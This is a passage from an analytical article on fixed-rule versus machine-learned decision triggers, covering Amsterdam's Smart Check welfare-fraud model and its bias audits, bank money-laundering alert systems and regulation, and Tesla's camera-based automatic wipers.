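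The 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline is 0.10 and an applicant gets +0.30 for earlier benefits, −0.20 for assets and +0.25 for several addresses, while the other twelve inputs cancel out. The total is 0.45 and the score is 0.61, so the model flags the application. Without the address points, the score would be 0.55 and the model would not flag it. Anyone with the tables can do this sum by hand, but the trigger is still learned because the points come from past cases.

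The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postal codes that might stand in for ethnic background. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had objected to using age. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm to find them was disproportionate.

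Leaving out a characteristic does not remove its influence. If people from one group have moved house more often, for example, the number of addresses a person has had partly indicates their group.

### Labels from past investigations

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each of which city staff had labelled as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled non-Dutch people as worth investigating more often than Dutch people, the model would have learned to repeat the mistake.

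Even with accurate labels, the training data would have been unrepresentative, because it covered only people the city had already decided to investigate. More than half of them were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all beneficiaries. The model therefore learned to distinguish between people who had all aroused suspicion, but it had to screen everyone who applied.

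### The first test and four measures of fairness

The city first tried the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

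Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the group that it wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share it wrongly flags among people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
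| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate mainly measured efficiency.

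No adjustment could have made all four measures equal, because an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure when the groups' base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Suppose a model caught half of the deserving cases in both groups and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. About 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, against 29% for non-Dutch applicants, even though its error rates were the same for both groups. Some changes can still improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

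The city also measured the caseworkers' own errors, which few organisations do before replacing a human process. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used to fit it. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western nationality. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the opposite. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and the label, so inputs that correlated with nationality earned fewer points.

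Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. That figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary applications if the test cases had the same mix as the training data, in which more than half deserved investigation.

The correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch people. It also worsened the disparity for full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, for example.

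### The live pilot

From June to August 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on all incoming applications, though its own accounts date the start of the pilot to April. According to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch legal article on protection against risk profiling, staff checked each flagged application against six questions on matters such as income and residence status. They then sent it either to investigators or back for ordinary processing. A flag therefore did not automatically lead to an investigation, and the model rejected nobody. Applicants could refuse to let the model process their data, but none did.

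Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. The model was meant to reduce investigations and make them more likely to be warranted. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed from the old process.

The bias also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The caseworkers' bias was in the same direction.

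Nobody has established why. The reweighting corrected for the link between nationality and the label in old investigations, so it would have overcorrected if that link was weaker among new applicants. City staff also decided which flags were wrong, so a change in their judgements could look like a change in the model.

Chance may have contributed too. If 300 of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean about 165 wrongly flagged women and 135 wrongly flagged men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. A pilot of this size could detect a large disparity between men and women but could not confirm or rule out a moderate one, and the uncertainty would be greater for smaller groups.

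### Why the model flagged too many people

The increase in investigations is easier to explain, using the table's figures for Dutch applicants. The model flagged 34.58% of them, and 39.60% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and rightly flagged 20.9%. The wrongly flagged applicants were 25.86% of those not worth investigating, so about 53% of Dutch applicants were not worth investigating and 47% were. The model therefore had a sensitivity of about 44% (20.9/47) and a positive predictive value of about 60%.

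A base rate of 47% resembles the training data and is far from the 7% that caseworkers flagged. For 10,000 applicants, with the model's sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged, the two base rates give these results:

| Base rate | Deserving cases | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 4,700 | about 2,090 | about 1,370 | 60% |
| 7% | 700 | about 310 | about 2,405 | 11% |

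The 11% illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate what happened in the pilot. It assumes that the model's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both populations. They may differ, because the innocent people in the training data had all looked suspicious to someone, and ordinary applicants should be easier to clear. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged. Nobody measured the true share of cases that deserved a flag, which could be higher or lower because caseworkers miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

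The pilot's numbers provide a check that doesn't depend on the first assumption. If 7% of the 1,582 applications deserved investigation, there were about 111 such cases. Even if the model had caught every one, only 27% of its 408 flags would have been right.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. It could have been far too low, because of the difference in base rates between the training data and the population. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a training case did. In a population where 7% deserve investigation and the inputs otherwise behave the same way, that score would mean a chance of about 9%. Under these assumptions, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93 to flag only people who were more likely than not to deserve investigation.

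Lighthouse Reports says that raising the cut-off would easily have solved this part of the problem. It would have reduced the number of flags, but the model would also have missed more cases that deserved one. By the calculation above, the original model already missed more than half of the Dutch cases that deserved a flag at 0.56. To choose a sensible cut-off, the city needed a sample of ordinary applications with known answers, including some that the model had not flagged and no caseworker had found suspicious.

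### The lost comparison

The pilot could not show whether the model did better than caseworkers on the same applications, because the model had fully replaced their screening. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time, which seems to contradict this. Çapkurt's description may reconcile the two accounts. Staff reviewed the applications Smart Check flagged, but they already knew about the flag, so their review was not an independent screening.

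A better design would have kept both triggers running. Caseworkers could have screened every application without seeing the model's score, and investigators could have checked the cases that either the caseworkers or the model selected, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample would have let the city estimate the true base rate. The hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model similarly kept the first version running in the background.

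Published accounts of the pilot disagree. According to the project history on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt likewise reports that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found more investigations and almost no improvement in the hit rate. The two sides may have counted errors at different stages, before or after the checklist, but neither had a group of similar applications that caseworkers had screened in the old way at the same time.

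### The city's case and the end of the project

Before the pilot, the city argued in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, a public description of the system, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also said the model judged applications better, which would reduce unnecessary investigations. Those claims rested on the earlier tests, and the live results on bias did not support them.

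The city's evaluators called the pilot's bias analysis inconclusive. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test it for about another year. The city council accepted the alderman's decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

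Çapkurt points out that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter about the city's algorithms in general, accepted that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in a model. The city sent it in October 2023, the month before the alderman stopped the project. Yet when Smart Check ended, applications went back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

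Andrew (2025), in the statistics blog post *The Limits of Ethical AI*, suggests instead that a new system should produce better overall outcomes than the procedure it replaces, and that the authorities could compensate people whom it wrongly classifies. Better overall outcomes are a more sensible test than certainty, but applying that test requires the comparison that the pilot gave up. Someone must also decide how much a needless home visit counts against a debt that an earlier check would have prevented, which statistics cannot settle.

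### What openness could and could not do

The model's tables were open to inspection, but they did not reveal the main faults. A table can show that having several addresses adds 0.25 points, but not whether the old investigators judged people with several addresses fairly, how many such people will apply next summer, or whether 0.56 is the right cut-off for them. An explainable boosting machine makes it easier to establish why an applicant was flagged, which is one part of auditability, but an auditor still needs outcome data to determine how often the flags are wrong.

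The city's willingness to publish did more good than the form of the model. In response to a records request, it released code, documentation and several versions of the model. It could not share individual applicants' data under European privacy law, so city officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this arrangement was the first of its kind (*The Limits of Ethical AI*). The totals covered eight demographic groups, three sets of data and the model before and after reweighting. This let journalists follow the bias from one stage to the next, and they found the problem with parents that the city had missed. Rotterdam told the same newsroom that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

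In the audit, outsiders had to trust the totals that officials sent them, though they saw no sign of tampering. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The overall findings stayed the same.

It is also unclear how much the openness helped applicants. The city told them about Smart Check on the application form, and Dutch case law requires a public body to be able to explain why it singled someone out for a check. The city could have used the tables to explain each flag, but Çapkurt could not tell from the published documents whether it gave flagged applicants that explanation.

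## Money-laundering alerts in banks

Money laundering is hiding the source of criminal money, often by passing it through a series of ordinary-looking transactions. The law requires banks to watch for it. Software scans payments and raises alerts, analysts examine the alerts, and the bank sends a national financial intelligence unit a report of any activity it cannot explain. The software has traditionally used fixed rules, but banks have begun to replace or supplement them with learned models.

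Money-laundering alerts are harder to evaluate than sepsis alerts or welfare checks because launderers can study the trigger and change their behaviour to avoid it, and hardly anyone finds out about the cases it misses.

### A rule against deposits just under the limit

The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, an industry paper from 2026, describes a typical rule that raises an alert if a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. Someone with €45,000 of drug money can avoid the alert by making five deposits of €9,000. Bankers call this structuring, or smurfing.

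To catch it, a bank adds a second rule, which the industry calls a monitoring scenario. For example, using invented limits, the rule might raise an alert when a customer makes at least three cash deposits of between €8,000 and €10,000 within 30 days. The software counts the customer's cash deposits that fall within that range and period. A third deposit of €9,000 sets off the alert, and anyone with the bank statement can confirm that the deposits met the rule.

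The rule also flags a butcher who pays in about €9,000 every week. This is a specification error, because the rule treats all cash near the limit as suspicious. Such rules usually cover one aspect of a customer's behaviour, so a rule about cash doesn't take the customer's type of business into account.

*Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, roughly estimates that 90–95% of monitoring alerts are false, which means a positive predictive value of 5–10%. One of the estimate's two sources is the software company Oracle. False alerts are expensive to review. The report cites a director of a large financial institution who told a supervisor that a single manual review wipes out the economic benefit of having an ordinary customer. Banks sometimes drop customers who cost too much to check.

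The launderer can also adapt to the rules, unlike a patient screened with the SIRS rule. Six deposits of €7,500 avoid both rules, and so do five deposits of €9,000 spread over three banks, because no bank receives more than two. The bank could lower the bottom of its range to €5,000, but it would then flag many more shopkeepers, and the launderer could adapt again.

Legal reporting limits are public, and a launderer can probe a bank's private limits by making deposits and noticing which ones prompt questions. Some limits are so loose that launderers have little need to evade them. In 2013 DNB, the Dutch central bank, found that several scenarios at de Volksbank were very generic and had relatively high limits. Still, BIS considers rules effective against common schemes, including deposits designed to avoid reporting requirements. Rules do worse when the signs of a scheme are spread over many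 accounts and kinds of payment.

### What a learned model does instead

A learned model combines many measurements of a customer's behaviour into a score. These might include the number of cash deposits in a week, how fast money leaves the account, how many different people the customer pays, and transfers to high-risk countries. The butcher's steady history and payments to suppliers could lower the score enough to prevent an alert, while the model might still flag a student with the same deposits.

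A bank needs labels to train such a model. The Dutch Banking Association lists three that banks use: whether an analyst escalated the case, whether the bank reported the customer to the authorities, and whether it closed the account. It says none of them is a gold standard. As in Amsterdam, the labels come from past investigations, so they record what investigators thought. Banks also over-report to avoid penalties, according to BIS, so some of the "suspicious" customers in the training data will be innocent.

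A laundering scheme that the old rules never flagged, and that no one found by other means, appears in the training data as normal behaviour. A model fitted to those labels may learn to give it a low risk score.

Banks can do without labels by using unsupervised models, which look for unusual behaviour. But most unusual customers are not criminals, and the Dutch Banking Association says that these models generally raise more false alerts than models trained on labels.

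Banks use learned models in two ways. A triage model scores the alerts that rules have already raised and closes the low-scoring ones without human review. Because both the rule and the model must flag a case before a person reviews it, this can reduce false alerts but cannot catch a launderer whom the rules missed. A model can instead score every customer and raise alerts itself. It may then find schemes that the rules miss, but it may also overlook some that they would have caught.

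Designers can recover some of the lost predictability by forcing a score to rise whenever a given measurement rises, so that a larger cash total never makes a customer look safer. They can also build a small model for each type of laundering, so analysts can see what kind of risk led to an alert, but separate models are worse at spotting combinations.

### Aurora: rules and models on invented payments

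Project Aurora compared rules with learned models. BIS generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. It planted two kinds of laundering scheme in the data, smurfing and long chains of transfers through many accounts. It then ran a set of rules and four learned models on the same payments, with data kept within each institution, pooled within each country, or pooled across all six countries.

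When each institution worked alone, the rules caught at most 25% of the launderers and the learned models caught more than twice as many. Most of the models trained on labels also raised about 40% fewer false alerts. Because these models did better on both measures, the choice of cut-off can't explain the result. The best model was a graph neural network, which uses the pattern of connections between accounts. It caught about 80% of launderers when given data from all six countries.

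Pooling data nationally increased the reduction in false alerts to about 75%, but that figure compares models using national data with rules using one institution's data. The rules also improved with national data. The 40% reduction is therefore a better estimate of the effect of changing the method, and the rest of the gain came at least partly from having data on more payments.

The larger problem is that BIS simulated the launderers, so every label was correct. It also limited each scheme to 14 days and assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time. These are ideal conditions for a learned model. Real launderers adapt, and real labels miss those who were never caught. Finextra's *BIS explores use of data, tech and collaboration to combat money laundering* reports that BIS ran the project with Lucinity, an Icelandic company that sells AI software, so a vendor had a part in the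 comparison. BIS concluded that tests in real-world conditions were essential.

### Hertha: what happens when the scheme is new

BIS's next project, Hertha (2025), came closer to the problem of criminals who adapt. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes how the Hub and the Bank of England simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. They planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, trained models on seven types, and held back the other three to represent schemes absent from the training data.

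Every model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so the results are comparable. The table shows the percentage of illicit accounts that each arrangement caught:

| Arrangement | Known schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| Payment system, model trained without labels | 8% | 5% | 6% |

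In Hertha, the learned model's sensitivity fell from 52% to 33% when the scheme was new. The model still caught some unfamiliar schemes, which a narrow rule probably would not, but a bank that tested it only on familiar schemes would overestimate it. Hertha does not show whether learned models beat rules, because the banks in the simulation already used a learned model.

The model trained without labels did far worse. Of its alerts, 92–95% were false, which is as bad as the usual estimate for rules, so training without labels would not be an easy way to avoid their faults.

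The schemes that Hertha called new were new to the model, but experts had already thought of all ten types. The simulated criminals also did not respond to being caught, so a launderer who noticed which accounts the bank was closing could do better than these schemes.

### The missing answers

BIS puts the amount laundered worldwide at $2–5 trillion a year, of which authorities seize less than 1%. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that most laundering goes unnoticed. A bank investigates the customers its alerts flag and almost no others, so it can estimate how many alerts are real but not how many launderers it missed.

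Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's customers launder money, a number the bank does not know, and that it replaces its rules with a learned model:

| | Rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Launderers caught | 500 | 400 |
| PPV | 5% | 20% |
| Launderers missed | 500 | 600 |

The bank sees that alerts have fallen by 80% and that each alert is four times as likely to be real. It cannot see the bottom row, where the new trigger is worse. It would notice that it was reporting 100 fewer customers, but might attribute that to less crime or less over-reporting.

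Vendors and banks nevertheless often advertise the fall in false alerts. Retail Banker International reports that one unnamed company used machine learning to cut falsely flagged transactions from 1,000 a day to 100. The figure is the company's own and comes without a count of missed cases, which matters because closing nine in ten alerts at random would also have cut false alerts by 90%.

Banks have only weak ways to learn about the launderers they miss. For example, a bank can check how many of the customers it reported under the old rules would also get an alert from the model. This measures agreement with the rules, so a model that found 500 launderers, none of whom the bank had reported under the old rules, would score zero.

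A bank can also investigate a sample of customers who scored below the cut-off. If one in 1,000 of those customers launders money, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no launderer, and the bank would need to investigate about 10,000 people to expect to find ten. The Dutch Banking Association acknowledges that such samples tend to be small and that analysts often check them less thoroughly, for example without contacting the customer, so the results are not equivalent to those of a full investigation.

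Another method is to run both triggers for a while and use their overlap to estimate the total number of launderers. If the rules catch 500 launderers, the model catches 400 and both catch 200 of the same ones, the model has found 40% of the rules' cases. If it also finds 40% of all launderers, there are 1,000 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. But a model trained on the results of the old rules will tend to catch the same people, which makes the estimate too low. With an overlap of 320, the same calculation gives 625 launderers, and the bank would conclude that the two triggers together had missed only 45, when they would have missed 420 if the true total were 1,000.

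Even so, a parallel run would show which reportable cases each trigger finds that the other misses. The Dutch Banking Association does not require a parallel run by default, and asks banks to show in other ways that the new model is effective. Because the other evidence is so poor, a bank that skips the parallel run loses one of the few direct comparisons available to it.

### bunq and the Dutch central bank

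bunq is a Dutch bank that operates through an app. Its dispute with DNB is often described as a fight over whether banks may use machine learning against money laundering, but the legal question was narrower.

Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with each customer. According to the trade publication Computable, DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer explicitly. bunq instead gave each one a "regular user profile", derived from customer data with the help of artificial intelligence, and could then monitor customers against it. *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, by the law firm Allen & Overy, describes limits in the profile such as an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. DNB objected that giving everyone the same profile did not establish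 anyone's purpose, and in 2019 it instructed bunq to change its methods.

bunq went to court, which banks rarely do against their supervisor. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled that the law did not prescribe a method for establishing a customer's purpose. bunq could therefore use its profile and base its monitoring on it. The tribunal upheld other parts of DNB's instruction, finding that bunq had not properly investigated where customers' money came from or handled politically exposed people, such as senior officials, as the law required.

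bunq (2022) presented the ruling as a victory for modern technology over an antiquated strategy. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) emphasised the breaches that the tribunal had confirmed, and promised to take the ruling into account in its talks with banks about technology. DNB was not against machine learning in general. In a 2022 letter, the Dutch Ministry of Finance reported that DNB wanted to give banks more room to use it for monitoring transactions and classifying customers by risk. The ruling settled that bunq's method was lawful, and as Allen & Overy describe it, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the method caught more launderers.

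In a later case involving a mixed system, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million in May 2025 for failings between January 2021 and May 2022. The main reason, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), was that bunq had not properly followed up signals and irregularities in four high-risk customer files. bunq appealed in November 2025.

DNB had also asked for all the customers' transactions, including those that had raised no alert. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision rejecting bunq's objection to the fine, says that one of the four customers never triggered an alert despite a transaction pattern that was striking for someone so young. For two others, DNB could not understand why the system had not flagged some transactions when it had flagged others, some of them much smaller.

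bunq said that combining rules with machine learning had made its monitoring more effective. It also argued that no system is watertight and that catching more cases means accepting more false alerts. DNB agreed that no system is perfect but said that analysts who looked at the customer's whole history could have found the missed transactions.

These files cannot show that machine learning caused the misses, because DNB does not say which part of the system failed, and badly written rules can also flag a small payment and ignore a large one. DNB had also picked high-risk customers, so four bad files are weak evidence of bunq's overall miss rate. The case does show why poor auditability is a practical problem. With written limits and a record of which rule fired, a supervisor can work out why one payment raised an alert and another did not. DNB could not do this at bunq, and bunq maintained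 that the law did not require it to check why particular transactions had raised no alert.

### The American guidance of April 2026

American regulators treat fixed rules and learned models differently in their written guidance. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued guidance, known as SR 26-2, on the risks of using models. It replaced general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering.

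The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no such theory behind their design or use. The rule that counts three deposits near €10,000 is therefore outside the guidance. If the bank replaces the rule with a learned model that watches for the same structured deposits, the guidance applies.

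The exclusion may not apply to a rule whose limits came from statistical analysis. If a bank chose the €8,000 figure by studying past deposits, the rule's design is arguably based on a statistical theory.

Once a trigger counts as a model, good practice under the guidance is normally to validate it before first use, monitor it afterwards and have independent experts challenge it. The effort should match the risk. A model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions it needs, and the guidance generally treats models that serve regulatory requirements as riskier. A complex learned model for detecting laundering would rank fairly high on both grounds. The bank should validate the model even if a vendor supplies it and keeps the code secret.

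The guidance is not compulsory. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It would cover a bank that replaced the deposit rule with a conventional learned model but not one that used a language model, although the bank's own risk management should still determine the controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

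The guidance does not ask a bank to validate a fixed rule, even though a rule that anyone can check by hand can still miss most launderers. It makes sense to examine a learned model more closely, but the extra work of moving to one gives a bank a reason to keep a poor rule.

The extra validation may also reveal less than it would for other kinds of models. A central part of validation is comparing a model's outputs with what happened. A lender can wait to see who repays, but a bank looking for launderers learns the truth mainly about the customers it investigates.

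## Rain-sensing wipers and unexpected braking in Tesla cars

Tesla owners have complained for years that their automatic wipers scrape across dry glass. Most carmakers that offer automatic wipers fit a sensor that measures water on the windscreen. Tesla instead uses the cameras that its driver-assistance software already needs. A neural network, a learned model made up of many layers of simple calculations, estimates from the camera images whether it is raining. In 2021 Tesla also began leaving out the forward radar that had helped its cars measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. Later that year, complaints that the cars were slowing down for no reason began to rise.

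### How an optical rain sensor works

An optical rain sensor sits behind the rear-view mirror and shines infrared light into the windscreen so that it hits the outer surface at about 45 degrees from the perpendicular. Light inside glass cannot escape into air if it hits the surface at more than about 41 degrees, so when the windscreen is dry, nearly all of the light bounces back to a detector. Where water covers the glass, the limit rises to about 61 degrees, so much of the light escapes into the water and less returns.

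The sensor reports the percentage of light that comes back, according to a Mercedes repair manual on the website Operation CHARM. To use invented figures, a dry windscreen might return 98%, and the wipers might start when the reading falls below 90%. If drizzle lowers the reading to 85%, the wipers sweep the glass and the reading recovers. They then stop until more drops land. Photonics Online's *Clear Vision* explains that heavier rain lowers the reading further and the controller wipes faster. Real products can be more elaborate because carmakers often write their own rain-sensing programs, but this is the basic fixed-rule trigger.

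In the patent *Compact moisture sensor with collimator lenses and prismatic coupler*, Teder argues that optical sensors have an advantage over other kinds because water disturbs the beam much as it disturbs the driver's view.

The sensors can also trigger a false wipe when the sun sweeps across the windscreen on a roundabout, according to Melexis' *Introducing the next-generation of rain light sensing*. The designer can make the system check two or three times before it wipes, but then it responds more slowly to real rain. Melexis sells a chip that separates sunlight from the sensor's own beam, which gives the company a reason to emphasize the problem. The sensors also monitor only a small patch of glass, so they miss rain that falls elsewhere.

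### Deep Rain

Tesla fitted ordinary rain sensors until it introduced its own hardware for Autopilot, the system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, according to Tesla Info's *Tesla Deep Rain*. The newer cars at first had no automatic wipers. The camera-based version arrived around the start of 2018, and Tesla labelled it a beta, as Teslarati reported at the time.

Tesla left out the rain sensor at least partly to save money. *Why Are Tesla's Automatic Wipers Such Garbage?* (Levin, 2024) quotes an engineer's estimate that a sensor would cost the company from under a dollar to ten dollars per car. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, told a conference in 2018 that the company "famously tries to save money all over the place". According to Karpathy, the chief executive, Elon Musk, had reasoned that people can see raindrops, so cameras could detect them too.

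Karpathy was an advocate of replacing written rules with neural networks. A 2018 talk that CleanTechnica's *Tesla Director Of AI Discusses Programming A Neural Net For Autopilot* (2018) describes called the older method "software 1.0" and the newer one "software 2.0". The wipers show what the change means for the people who have to fix mistakes. An engineer who finds a bad limit in a rule can change the limit. Karpathy's model at first classified tunnels and smudges as rain, and the team had to collect and label a great many more pictures of what was and wasn't rain. (A smudge can also let light escape from an optical sensor, so this mistake is not peculiar to cameras.)

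In 2019 Tesla released a new wiper network that Musk had called Deep Rain. Electrek's *Tesla releases auto wiper update trained by new deep neural net* reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla said it had trained the network on more than a million images to detect water droplets and other signs of bad weather. Tesla also said it would record any manual change of wiper speed and use it to train later versions.

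These corrections are easy to collect but unreliable as labels. A driver who turns the wipers up may want to clear rain, spray from a lorry or a squashed insect, and drivers differ in how much water they tolerate. When a driver leaves the setting alone, the wiper speed may have been right, or the driver may not have bothered to correct it.

According to Electrek's 2024 article *Tesla is updating its notoriously bad auto wipers ‘soon’*, Deep Rain "only barely improved the situation". In May 2023 Musk apologised to an owner and explained that the wipers used "one of the last neural nets to be updated to surround video", as Teslarati's *Elon Musk apologizes for Tesla’s quirky auto wipers, hints at improvements* reports. Until then the network had judged the weather from a single frame from one camera. In 2024 Musk said that a new version had fixed the wipers, but several owners reported the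 same faults as before within about a week, according to Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk says Tesla auto wiper issues are fixed in FSD v12.3.3*.

Outside accounts disagree on when the promised change to several cameras happened. Teslarati's *Tesla’s troublesome Auto Wipers get a major upgrade* dates it to an update in 2023, while *Tesla fixes automatic wipers with a new surround‑video vision system*, on the fan site TeslaMagz, dates it to February 2026. Owners can look behind the mirror to see whether a car has a rain sensor, but they can't tell which network runs the wipers or what images it uses.

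### The friction check of April 2026

Tesla North's *Tesla “Solves” Auto Wipers* (2026) reports that on 10 April 2026 the Tesla engineer Yun-Ta Tsai confirmed another fleet-wide change to the wipers. The car now estimates the friction between the blades and the glass, which can be more than three times higher on a dry windscreen than on a wet one.

Tesla's patent application, *Wiper Friction Estimation for Autowiper Performance Improvement* (2026), describes how a car can estimate wiper friction. The car measures the electrical power that goes into the wiper motor and subtracts the power that speeds up or lifts the blade and the power lost to air resistance. The remainder is mostly friction. The software averages the remainder over roughly the middle two-thirds of the sweep, where the blade moves at a fairly steady speed, and compares the average with set limits for wet and dry glass.

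Suppose, again with invented figures, that the motor draws 40 watts, 10 watts go to other losses, and the limit for dry glass is 25 watts. The remaining 30 watts exceed the limit, so the software treats the glass as dry and makes the wipers less sensitive, even if the neural network has detected rain.

Eight years after switching its wipers to camera control, Tesla has therefore added a fixed rule and an independent physical measurement to its learned trigger. In its patent application, Tesla also criticises infrared rain sensors for false wipes and for failing to distinguish well between rain, ice and dirt. Patent applicants have an incentive to criticise existing technology, but Melexis concedes that Tesla is partly right.

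The friction check works only while the blades are moving, because it relies on readings from the motor. It can cut short a dry wipe but can't detect drizzle before the first wipe, so the car still depends on its cameras or the driver to start the wipers.

After the update, Teslarati described dry wiping as rare but said that many owners still found the speed wrong in rain. In July 2026, Tesla's manual for the Model Y still labelled the automatic setting a beta and recommended manual control for drivers who were uncertain about it. According to Tesla's *Wipers and Washers*, the wipers also return to the automatic setting whenever the driver engages the self-driving software, so a driver who prefers manual control has to select it again each time.

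### Looking for a test of the wipers

Nearly all of this evidence consists of complaints and of statements by Musk and Tesla's engineers. The complaints don't show how often the wipers fail, because nobody counts the hours in which they work, and jokes about wipers starting on sunny days spread further online than reports of wipers working properly. The statements are stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own product, and Tesla has repeatedly announced fixes for the wipers.

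Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of Tesla's wipers with a rain sensor. The closest is an informal experiment in *Tesla Auto Wipers*, in which Singh covered a Tesla's windscreen with sticky notes and looked at the camera images. The wide-angle camera barely captured the notes, and the main camera showed only a trace of them along the bottom edge. Drops that land in front of the cameras are also out of focus, because the lenses are set for the road ahead. Singh adds that owners can sprinkle water on the glass to confirm that the wipers respond only when it lands directly in front of the cameras.

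This explains how a windscreen can be covered in water before the wipers move, but not how often that happens. An optical sensor also monitors a small patch, but it has the advantage of measuring the glass itself, whereas Tesla's cameras have to detect a blur in front of a distant scene.

A proper test would run both triggers on the same car over the same drives, adjust one so that both missed the same number of wet minutes, and count the minutes in which each wiped dry glass. That count needs many hours of dry driving. If it rains during 5% of driving time, a trigger that wipes in every wet minute and only 1% of dry ones will still do about a sixth of its wiping on dry glass.

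Tesla's wipers were probably worse than an ordinary rain sensor for most of the period since 2018. It is harder to say how much of that was due to the neural network, because Tesla changed the sensor and the method together. A hand-written rule using the same blurred images would probably have done even worse. Chris Fox, the engineer who estimated the sensor's cost for Levin, suspected that the cameras were the problem, since Tesla designed them mainly to detect lanes and vehicles.

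### Time to collision

A wrong decision by the wipers is usually a nuisance. The same cameras also help to determine when the car slows down, and the basic quantity there is time to collision, the distance to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

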